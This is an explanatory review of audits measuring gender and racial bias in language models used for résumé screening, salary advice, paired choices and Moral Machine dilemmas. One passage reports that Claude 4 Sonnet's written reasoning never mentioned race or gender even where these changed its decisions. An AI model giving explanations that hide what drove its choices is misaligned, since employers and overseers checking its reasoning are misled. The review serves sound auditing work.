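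| Somewhat qualified | 48.6% (9.9) | 57.8% (3.6) | 34.3% (5.9) |
| Not qualified | 0.3% (0.1) | 10.1% (1.0) | 2.9% (0.7) |
| No description | 76.6% (2.1) | 51.1% (7.2) | 32.1% (5.6) |

Mistral-7b shows the pattern most clearly. It accepted 98.47% of white women and 98.46% of white men when the prompt called them highly qualified. When the prompt called them "somewhat qualified", it accepted 42.90% of the women and 52.83% of the men, a gap of 9.9 percentage points in favour of men. When the prompt called them unqualified, it rejected almost everyone. In all three models, the gaps are smallest where the model rejects nearly all applicants. For Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b, but not Llama2-13b, the largest gap is in the row nearest to 50% acceptance.

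This is partly arithmetic, because a name can only change a fairly close decision. Mistral-7b's gap between somewhat qualified white men and women is about 0.40 in log-odds. A preference of the same strength would lower the acceptance rate of highly qualified white women by only about 0.7 points, since nearly all of them are accepted anyway. The actual gap among highly qualified applicants was zero, so the name also seems to have had less influence when the rest of the prompt made the answer clear.

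The gender gap among Mistral-7b's borderline candidates also depended on ethnicity. White women were 9.9 points behind white men, but Hispanic women were 6.0 points ahead of Hispanic men, and Black women were 2.6 points ahead of Black men. Averaged over the three groups, men led by only 0.4 points, so an audit that reported gender alone would have missed these gaps.

An audit's result therefore depends heavily on how strong its invented applicants are. If most are obviously good or hopeless, the gap will be small even for a model with a strong preference. The damage at a real employer likewise depends on how many applicants are near the cutoff for acceptance.

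### Scores out of 100

When a model only gives scores, a cutoff can still divide applicants into accepted and rejected. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024; final version in PNAS Nexus, 2025), Jiafu An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, rather than using matched pairs, and assigned each résumé a name.

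On a 100-point scale, GPT-3.5 scored Black women an average of 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. It usually gave multiples of five, so even a 0.30-point average drop could mean that about 6 résumés in 100 fell by five points. About 35% of résumés scored at least 80. With that score as the cutoff, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

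Comparing Black and white applicants without separating them by gender gives a difference of just 0.07 points on the 100-point scale, because Black women's advantage over white women largely offsets Black men's disadvantage. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary of later work covering five leading models, also stresses the need to look at race and gender together.

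### Realistic details in the prompt

Simple instructions against bias had worked well in earlier tests, such as the one on Claude 2.0. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether those instructions would still work in prompts that looked more like an employer's. They took 111 real résumés from the information technology field, changed the names, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

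In the simple version, the four models with downloadable weights all had racial gaps below 2 points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had also shown almost no gap in the simple version but now developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

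Meta's description of its culture includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour minorities. Removing those phrases made little difference. Details about General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps.

The effects of prompt details were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, which left little room for a gap to appear, so the researchers used an older Claude model for this part.

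The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender had changed the decision, and found no mention of either. An employer who checks a model's explanations for signs of discrimination could therefore miss it.

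Removing names may not help either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks deleted names and listed membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so this cue isolates race less well than a name does.

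Their proposed fix works inside the model. As a model processes text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about white people, and took the difference as a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. While the model reads a real application, the fix moves its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. If v is the list of activations, u the direction (with length one) and b the midpoint, the new activations are

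v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The method reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only cue was the college, although the researchers had calculated the directions from the short synthetic prompts of Tamkin and colleagues. Acceptance rates in previously unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. The method requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could test it only on open models, and an employer who rents a commercial model can't use it.

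The test still differed from real screening because most of the prompts had no detailed job description. Every prompt also contained an instruction against bias, so the main results don't show how large the gaps would be without one.

### Fourteen models and the claim of a reversal

Gao and colleagues tested a wider range of models with a much plainer prompt that gave no instructions about discrimination. Besides the 24,024 pairs in which only the race suggested by the name differs, they tested 13 of their 14 models on 48,048 pairs that differ in gender. The postings were for entry-level jobs with titles such as "analyst", "coordinator" and "assistant". The table gives each gap in percentage points and the group it favours. Gaps marked "n.s." are not significant at the 5% level.

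| Model | Release | Acceptance rate, race test | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 white | 1.92 men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 0.35 Black (n.s.) | 5.80 women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 Black | 1.85 women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 Black | 0.84 women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024, as listed | 46% | 0.70 Black | 0.41 women |
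| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | 0.16 Black (n.s.) | 0.53 women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | 0.37 Black | 0.03 women (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 0.16 Black (n.s.) | 0.68 women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.04 Black | 2.12 women |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | 0.40 Black | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | 1.04 Black | 0.63 women |
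| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 0.14 Black (n.s.) | 0.11 men (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | 0.67 Black | 0.18 women |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 Black | 0.67 women |

(Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in late 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 a year later, so either the name or the date in that row is wrong.)

Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias reversed between model generations. They suggest that early models reproduced the preference for white names in their training text, that later post-training made models favour minorities, and that developers are now moving towards neutrality.

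None of the 13 later models, which come from eight developers, significantly favours white names with this prompt, so that part of the claim is well supported. GPT-3.5-turbo also stands out more than its 2.12-point racial gap suggests, because it accepted 91% of applicants, which left little room for a larger gap. On the log-odds scale its gap is roughly 0.26, about twice that of Llama-3.1-8B, whose gap in points is larger.

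But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, so the claim of a reversal across generations rests on one model and one prompt. Other audits from that period don't show the same starting point. Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured women and non-white people. Four studies also tested GPT-3.5 itself and got different results.

| Study | Task for GPT-3.5 | Race or ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
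| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over white ones | Favoured women |
| Haozhe An and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection email | Little difference between Black and white, Hispanic men lowest | Favoured women by about 2.3 points |
| Jiafu An and colleagues | Score invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Favoured Black women over white women, white men over Black men | Favoured women |
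| Gao and colleagues | Answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen | Favoured white names by 2.12 points | Favoured men by 1.92 points |

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so the four teams may not have tested the same version. Even so, three of the four found that it preferred women, although it is supposed to represent a generation of models that preferred men. Gaebler and colleagues mention a 2024 audit by Haim and others that found disparities in the opposite direction from their own, so some early models may well have favoured white applicants or men in some tasks, but this doesn't show that the whole generation did.

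The suggested return to neutrality is also based narrowly on the OpenAI models, whose racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 0.61 in favour of Black names, and then to nearly zero. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

The paper also reports that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and on this basis suggests that the two tendencies have a common cause in post-training. The published race and gender gaps are weakly correlated (about 0.31) across the 13 models with both results. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, the correlation is −0.07, so the later models show no such tendency.

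The paper doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, when both tests used the same postings and the same kind of profile. If a difference in set-up can more than triple a model's acceptance rate, it might also affect a gap of 0.16 or 0.68 points.

When given a short prompt and asked for a one-word answer, most models since 2024 slightly favour Black names and women. This finding covers recent models and doesn't show how models have changed over time. It fits reasonably well with the hiring test by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which any Black-white difference was very small.

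### Opposite gaps by occupation

A gender gap near zero can also result from large gaps in opposite directions that cancel out. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, found this by comparing occupations. A team at Bocconi University in Milan had registered the plan for the study two and a half years earlier. According to Elass (2024), *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, models would write CVs as well as screen them, and the prompt would identify the applicant as a woman or a man, or leave gender out.

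The team used six models: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and GPT 5.4. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account of the paper. Each model wrote 60 résumés per occupation, so results for groups of occupations are more reliable than those for any single one.

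Women's applications scored about 2.7% lower than men's in occupations where women are less than 10% of the workforce, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80% of the jobs. Across all occupations, these differences nearly cancelled out. In a simulated shortlisting for the most male-dominated occupations, the modest difference in scores again led to a larger gap at the cutoff, with women making the list 4.8 percentage points less often than men.

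The gap had two sources. Antipov reports that models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, which is the effect a matched pair measures. The wording of the résumés also contributed to the gap, and matched pairs with identical text would not measure that. When writing for women, the models put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra tasks, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a separate program could still identify the intended gender of a résumé 81% of the time.

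The models also recommended paying women an average of 1.6% less than men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women, the difference reached about $186. When the researchers indicated gender through names instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more for them.

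Asking the models for gender neutrality changed little. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School points out in SMC España's collection of expert reactions, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), that asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the gap it was meant to close. Detailed information about education and experience made the résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the study followed no real applicants and covered only English-language prompts about the US labour market.

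Carrasco Farré thinks the occupational pattern explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, since a study's average depends on which jobs it includes. This explanation fits some of those studies. Gaebler and colleagues found higher ratings for women in teaching, where most workers are women. Haozhe An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 accepted more women than men as secretaries in all three ethnic groups, although only the rate for white men was significantly low. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Louis Lippens in which ChatGPT's gender bias appeared in jobs unusual for the applicant's gender.

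The occupational mix can't account for all the disagreement about gender, and it doesn't explain the results on race. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from information technology, a field with far more men than women, and still found gaps that favoured women. Jiafu An and colleagues split their 20 jobs at the median share of female workers, and women scored higher in both halves, although this split is much cruder than comparing jobs under 10% female with jobs over 80% female, and they tested a much older model.

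The average gap across 98 occupations hardly matters to an employer. Applicants to a roofing company would face the gap for a male-dominated trade, with no hiring in female-dominated trades to offset it.

### Overcorrection or a departure from the human pattern

Some researchers interpret gaps that favour women or minorities as overcorrection, meaning that training against racism and sexism went too far. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models with *JobFair*, a benchmark for gender bias in résumé scoring. They found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry, and called the pattern "overdebiasing". Tamkin and colleagues speculate that prompts collected to counteract prejudice against certain groups may have taught Claude 2.0 to view those groups more favourably in general. They also suggest that the people who rated the model's answers during training may have had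 different preferences from the median US voter.

The other interpretation compares models with human employers. In the large field experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers favoured white names by 2.1 points, so a model that favours neither group, or slightly favours Black names, departs from that pattern. Jiafu An and colleagues write that such systems could reduce gender bias, though not necessarily racial bias.

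These interpretations are compatible, because one is about what caused the gap and the other is about how it compares with people's decisions. A model could favour Black names because of its training and also differ from employers, though the evidence for each claim is different.

Overcorrection would explain why gaps in favour of Black names and women appear in models from so many developers. It also fits the results of Karvonen and Marks, whose models favoured these groups despite explicit instructions not to discriminate. But a general tilt towards disadvantaged groups should not leave Black men behind white men, as in Jiafu An's study, or Hispanic men last, as in much of Haozhe An's. Claude 2.0 disfavoured older people while favouring women, although its training may have addressed age less. And the six models in the PNAS study disfavoured women in the jobs where there would have been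 the most bias to correct. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI decisions about people* reports another complication, which is that models that preferred women in side-by-side comparisons with men came close to parity when they assessed résumés individually.

The comparison with humans also differs between gender and race. Kline and colleagues found no overall gender gap among employers, so a model that accepts women 2 points more often is departing from parity rather than reversing a human preference for men. The PNAS results look much more like the human labour market, with each gender at a disadvantage where it is in the minority.

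Researchers also disagree about whether such gaps are acceptable. Gao and colleagues hold that a screener which favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Tamkin and colleagues leave open how far positive discrimination should be corrected, since countries and institutions differ on affirmative action, and offer their prompts as a way for others to adjust the correction. The definition of disparate treatment applies whichever group gains, so it covers a white man who loses an interview because his name signals his group, even if human recruiters would have favoured him.

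Whether post-training produced the gaps is easier to test than the moral question. If it did, the gaps should be smaller, absent or reversed in the same model before post-training. Testing this requires access to both versions, so hiring audits of finished commercial models cannot do it, however many résumés they use.

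## Hiring experiments that compare applicants side by side

A model that judges applicants one at a time can accept or reject both versions of a matched pair, but when it has to choose between two people, accepting one means rejecting the other. The two groups' acceptance rates then add up to 100%, so a model that chooses the woman in 55% of pairs has a gap of 10 points in favour of women.

A forced choice also lets small preferences decide more cases. Suppose a model scores two candidates, adds a small bonus b to the woman's score and picks the higher total. If men and women are equally good on average, and the score differences within pairs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then

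share of pairs in which the model chooses the woman = Φ(b ÷ s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A bonus one-tenth the size of s gives 54%, and a bonus equal to s gives 84%. If the two applications are identical, s is zero and the woman wins every time, however tiny the bonus. The gap therefore depends on how closely the candidates match as well as on how strong the preference is. That makes it hard to compare with a gap from applications judged singly.

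### A position effect that looks like gender bias

The order of the candidates can also affect a model's choice. Suppose gender has no effect, but the model picks the first candidate in the prompt 64% of the time. A researcher runs 100 pairs with the woman always first, then runs the same pairs with the man first.

| | Woman first | Man first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the woman | 64 | 36 | 100 |
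| Model chooses the man | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Apparent gap | 28 points, in favour of women | 28 points, in favour of men | none |

A researcher who stopped after the first 100 pairs would report a large preference for women. Sorting candidates by surname could cause the same mistake in a test for ethnic bias, because some groups' surnames cluster in certain parts of the alphabet.

With two candidates, researchers can easily run every pair in both orders. Eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders, so researchers shuffle the list for each prompt to average out the position effect. Both methods remove the position effect from the average gap but not from individual decisions. In the example, at least 28 of the 100 pairs get a different winner when the order changes, and an employer who runs each comparison once would not know which ones.

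### What the 85% figure counts

One widely quoted result comes from a kind of ranking that has no prompt order at all. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. These turn a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers put a name at the top of each of 554 résumés and calculated how similar each version was to job descriptions in the same occupation. With both lists scaled to length one,

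similarity = v(résumé) · v(job description)

The researchers then selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job. They scored each résumé separately, so candidates competed only because places were limited.

For each of the 27 combinations of three models and nine occupations, the researchers ran a significance test of whether Black and White names were equally common among the selected résumés. White names were significantly more common in 23 of the 27 tests (85.1%). The paper gives 8.6% for Black names, which isn't a whole number of tests, but it lists only two occupations where they were more common. Men's names were more common in 14 tests and women's in three.

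The University of Washington's press release *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) worded the result as "favored white-associated names 85% of the time". The 85% is the share of tests that found a statistically significant preference for White names, whether the gap was small or large. It is easy to misread as an applicant's chance of selection, or as the share of contests that White applicants win. Suppose a test compares 50,000 résumés with White names and 50,000 with other names, and selects 5,150 from the first group and 4,850 from the second. The selection rates are 10.3% and 9.7%, an impact ratio of 0.94, but the difference is statistically significant, so the test counts as a preference for White names. If all 27 tests came out this way, the headline figure would be 100%.

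The direction of the result also depended on which names the researchers used. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations in the US. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to White names that were about as frequent as the Black ones, Black names led in 14 tests and White names in six. The 85% figure may therefore partly reflect how these models handle rare names. The frequency counts are rough because they include other uses of the same word. For example, May is counted as the most frequent name in the study, presumably because it is also a month.

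The differences were larger when race and gender were considered together. White men's names were favored over Black men's in all 27 tests. Black women's names were favored over Black men's in 18 tests, and the reverse was true in four. White men's and White women's names fared about equally. These tests also used the more frequent White names, a choice that least affects the comparison between Black women and Black men.

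### Chosen more often but offered less

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, asked two chat models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, to pick one of eight job candidates distinguished only by first name. Each prompt named an occupation, stated that the candidates had similar education and experience, and listed one name for each combination of two genders and four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The researchers ran 400 such prompts for each of 40 occupations, in shuffled order.

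If names made no difference, a model would choose each of the eight groups about 50 times in 400. GPT-3.5 chose White women's names more often than any other group's in 28 of the 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. GPT-3.5 did not choose Hispanic names most often in any occupation. Like the 85% figure, these are counts of occupations, and a group can lead in an occupation with far less than half of the choices.

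The same models then recommended salaries for one candidate at a time, based on a short biography with gendered words removed. In nearly all occupations with a significant difference, they recommended less for candidates with women's names. The exceptions were "rapper" for both models, and "DJ" and "model" for Llama 3. The average difference was 0.73% in GPT-3.5 and 1.17% in Llama 3. GPT-3.5 recommended less for White women than for White men in 19 of 28 occupations and more in none, although it had picked White women most often in the other task. Both models rarely picked Black men from the list but recommended more for them than for White men in 16 of 28 occupations.

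It isn't clear what caused the reversals, because the two tasks differ in several ways. The model chose between people in one task and recommended a salary in the other, and only the salary prompts included a biography. But the results show that a model can favour a group in one hiring decision and disfavour it in another, so an audit of shortlisting can't establish that a model's salary recommendations are fair. Nghiem and colleagues advise against asking models to choose among several candidates, because they think this magnifies preferential treatment.

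### Paired CVs and the advantage of coming first

David Rozado's study, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, used full CVs and many more models. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, without names or gender cues. Rozado then gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He presented each pair twice, swapping the names between the CVs the second time. The swap also changed which gender came first, so neither the order nor the quality of the CVs could produce an overall gender gap.

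Rozado found that 22 models chose the woman over the man in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, a gap of 13.8 points and an impact ratio of 0.76. The preference for women was significant in every model. Women were chosen more often in all 70 professions, though the difference was not significant for carpenters. When the same models rated these CVs one at a time, the average scores were nearly equal, at 8.65 out of 10 for women and 8.61 for men.

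The published statistics somewhat overstate the certainty. The reported z of 34 treats the choices of women and of men as two separate samples, but choosing a woman always means rejecting a man. Counting each decision once gives a z of about 24, which is still overwhelming. For a single model, with about 1,400 decisions, the smallest significant gap between the rates at which women and men are chosen rises from about 3.7 percentage points to 5.2, before any correction for multiple tests. A few of the 22 individual results might no longer be significant.

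Position mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate in 63.5% of cases, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured whoever came first. Each gender came first equally often, so the results for each order can be calculated from the overall averages for position and gender.

| | Woman first | Man first |
|---|---|---|
| Models choose the woman | 70.4% | 43.4% |
| Models choose the man | 29.6% | 56.6% |

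A man listed first usually beat a woman listed second, despite the overall preference for women. An audit that always listed the man first would have found a 13.2-point gap in favour of men.

Even a label can have this kind of effect. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. The prompts contained no information about gender, so the 4.6-point gap in favour of men came from the labels. The gap disappeared when he alternated the labels, because men and women then had the favoured label equally often.

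Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share from 56.9% to 58.9%. Candidates of either gender with pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after their names won 53.0% of comparisons against candidates without them.

The models chose women more often in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. The PNAS study from November 2026 found a similar pattern, but women in that study scored below men in the most male-dominated occupations, while here they kept a lead in almost every profession. The studies used different models and tasks, and either could explain the difference.

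Rozado acknowledges that his CVs were closely matched, while those in a real applicant pool may not be. By the formula above, the same preference would produce a smaller gap in a more varied pool. But he argues that close matches are common in the final stage of hiring, when an employer has narrowed the field to a few similar candidates.

### Choosing whom to promote and whom to lay off

Rozado also wrote the January 2026 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The report is a policy paper with recommendations. It shares an author and much of its method with the CV study, so it isn't an independent replication. Its data are public, including every prompt and answer.

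The report extends the paired design to 24 scenarios and 20 models. Being chosen benefits the person in half of the scenarios, such as a promotion, a university place, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and harms them in the other half, such as a layoff, an eviction, an arrest or a deportation. Each pair of documents appears twice, with the genders swapped the second time, and each set of scenarios produced about 24,000 decisions. In the table, the acceptance rate for the harmful scenarios is the share of cases in which the model spared the person.

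| | Favourable outcomes | Unfavourable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice falls on the woman | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Acceptance rate, women | 56.4% | 51.3% |
| Acceptance rate, men | 43.6% | 48.7% |
| Gap, in favour of women | 12.8 points | 2.6 points |

Women had a significant advantage in 10 of the 12 favourable scenarios, all except medical triage and the organ transplant. Among the unfavourable scenarios, only relationship disputes showed a significant difference, with the models blaming the man more often. Women's share of favourable choices fell to 54.1% without the line stating gender, and the names presumably account for the remaining advantage.

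In principle, choosing which of two people to reject is the same decision as choosing which to accept. If a manager must lay off one of two employees, naming one means keeping the other. A model with the same preference in both situations would have picked the woman for the harmful outcome 43.6% of the time, but the models did so 48.7% of the time. They still favored women, but much less than when choosing whom to accept.

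The documents changed along with the direction of the question, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction is the reason. The models judged op-eds and application letters in the favourable scenarios, and incident reports and police files in the unfavourable ones. If one person in a police file has clearly behaved worse, gender is unlikely to change the choice. Clearer differences between the two people would also weaken the effect of the order in which they appear, and the results support this explanation. The models picked the first candidate 57.2% of the time for favourable outcomes, but the order effect was much weaker or absent for unfavourable ones.

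Models may also weigh merits more heavily when asked about promotions and faults more heavily when asked about layoffs, and may have learned to associate gender more closely with one than the other. To distinguish between the explanations, a researcher could show a model the same two personnel files and ask in one prompt whom to keep and in another whom to lay off. Until someone does this, an employer has no good reason to assume that a model that is even-handed about layoffs will be so about promotions.

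Ethnicity made much less difference. When the prompt stated it explicitly, the models chose White candidates slightly less often for favourable outcomes, but this difference disappeared when names were the only sign of ethnicity. No model showed significant ethnic differences in the unfavourable scenarios.

The Manhattan Institute recommends removing signs of gender and ethnicity, averaging several runs with the candidates in random order, and monitoring the results by group. Averaging deals with the position effect but takes more computing. Whether removing the signs works depends on what else the documents contain.

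### Details that remain after anonymisation

Rozado's CVs contained no gender cues apart from the ones he added, so removing those was bound to produce parity. Real résumés can contain other cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested résumés that had no names but included other personal details. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. There were five versions for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian, the study's term). One Chinese man's version lists Mandarin, a robotics club, repairing electronics and building computers. One Indian woman's version lists Tamil, a home economics club, cooking for temple food drives and gardening.

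Models identified the groups accurately, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.93 and nearly 1 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. The researchers then tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash, with details removed step by step. It could identify ethnicity from languages alone, and its score fell to 0.13 without them. It identified gender from several weaker clues, and its score rose from 0.47 with only languages to 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Thirty-two human volunteers did about as well once they had seen all the details.

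To measure the effect on hiring, the researchers had 18 models compare each version with the same résumé without the extra section. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted a tie as half a win. The table gives the average win rates when the models did not have to explain their choices.

| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
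| Mostly women | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Neither | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Every group did better than the résumé without extras, but the extras helped Malay and Indian candidates less. Chinese candidates led in all three types of job, by up to 6.9 points. In a separate test where the models scored résumés from 1 to 100, men's versions reached the top score more often than women's in all four ethnic groups. Asking for a short explanation before the decision narrowed the gaps in some models and widened them in others.

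Some of these details might matter for the job. A robotics club reasonably counts in favour of a software engineer, and every Caucasian version lists three languages while most of the others list two. Tan and colleagues also tested four models on résumés that differed only in languages, for jobs that did not ask for any in particular. All four picked the Chinese version most often, so hobbies can't be the whole explanation. Mandarin may still be useful at work, though, in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese. If the models favour the language itself, the issue is closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment, and the legal question would be whether the job requires that language.

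The details are also deliberately stereotyped, and Tan and colleagues present the results as a measure of how vulnerable the models are, not as an estimate of discrimination in real hiring. Most real résumés would give weaker signals, and they would include some that this test left out, such as the college names that affected the models' decisions in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Parasurama and Sedoc, cited by Wilson and Caliskan, found that women's résumés more often contain words like "cared" and "volunteered", and men's more often contain words like "repaired" and "competed".

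Removing names is still worthwhile because they change decisions but have no bearing on the work. However, a model may still be able to infer an applicant's group from the rest of the résumé. An employer could also delete hobbies, activities and any languages the job doesn't require, but would have to do so for every applicant. If the section listing these details were optional, applicants who left it out would be at a disadvantage, since résumés that included it were chosen about 60% of the time in this experiment.

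## Moral dilemmas about whom to save

Some audits ask the model which of two people, or two groups of people, to save instead of which of two job applicants to hire. As in side-by-side hiring tests, choosing one means rejecting the other, and the order of the options can affect the answer. But there are no qualifications to compare, so the prompt may say little beyond which group each person belongs to, and models refuse to answer much more often than in hiring tests.

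### The Moral Machine and its measure

Most of these audits build on the Moral Machine, a website where Edmond Awad and colleagues asked the public whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a crash. Their 2018 paper, *The Moral Machine experiment*, reports roughly 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. According to *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024), each visitor gets 13 dilemmas. Twelve each test a particular preference, such as between women and men, and one is entirely random. The dilemmas vary nine factors: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status and species, how many are on each side, whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

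The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average change in the probability of being spared when one attribute changes, say from elderly to young, while the others vary at random. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the attribute makes no difference on average. When every dilemma sets one group against the other, the AMCE is the difference between their acceptance rates, so an AMCE of 0.40 for youth means the acceptance rate is 40 percentage points higher for the young than for the elderly.

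Suppose a model answers 1,000 dilemmas that set young people against elderly people, and one side is always crossing illegally.

| | Dilemmas | Model spares the young | Model spares the elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young cross legally, elderly illegally | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| Elderly cross legally, young illegally | 500 | 220 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

The AMCE for youth is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. In the same answers, the model spared the side crossing legally in 480 + 280 = 760 dilemmas, so the AMCE for crossing legally is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. The two effects don't distort each other because each combination of age and legality appears equally often. If the young had been crossing legally in 800 of the 1,000 dilemmas, the same calculation would have given 0.71 for youth, even though the model was the same.

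The average can also hide exceptions. This model favours the young overall, but it spares the elderly more often when they are the ones obeying the law.

The public's answers are a questionable standard of fairness. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared human preferences by age, gender, income, politics and other traits, and found that every subgroup leaned the same way on all nine factors. People tended to spare women over men, fit people over large people, and people of higher social status over those of lower status, so a model that matched them exactly would spare executives over homeless people.

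### Language-model versions

Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models the dilemmas as text in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). The models' preferences differed from one another and from the public's. Takemoto tested only in English. Zhijing Jin and colleagues extended the approach to 19 models and more than 100 languages in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025).

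Vida and colleagues gave 6,500 dilemmas to 12 models in ten languages. The prompt told the model that it was a self-driving car and must type only "1" or "2". Preferences varied between languages within the same model and were often far from the public's. Llama 3 was among the furthest away and tended to save the smaller number of people, which is strange enough to suggest a misunderstanding. If a model thought the number meant the group to save, when it actually stood for the crash to cause, all its preferences would be reversed. The researchers also presented 13 dilemmas in a row in each conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers and repeat a pattern.

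Kim and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences depend on the character it is told to play. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model 10,000 dilemmas, with and without an opening line such as "You are a conservative person". To compare two personas, they took the difference between their AMCEs on each of the nine factors and combined the differences into a single distance:

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₉²)

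GPT-4o's answers when playing a conservative and when playing a progressive were 0.48 apart. That is the distance a change of 0.48 in one AMCE would produce if the other eight stayed the same. Much of the difference came from social status, where the progressive persona reversed GPT-4o's usual preference for high-status people. Conservatives and progressives among the site's visitors hardly differed on these dilemmas, so GPT-4o exaggerated the political division. Many commercial products assign the model a role in a hidden instruction, and an audit without that instruction may measure different preferences from the ones users encounter.

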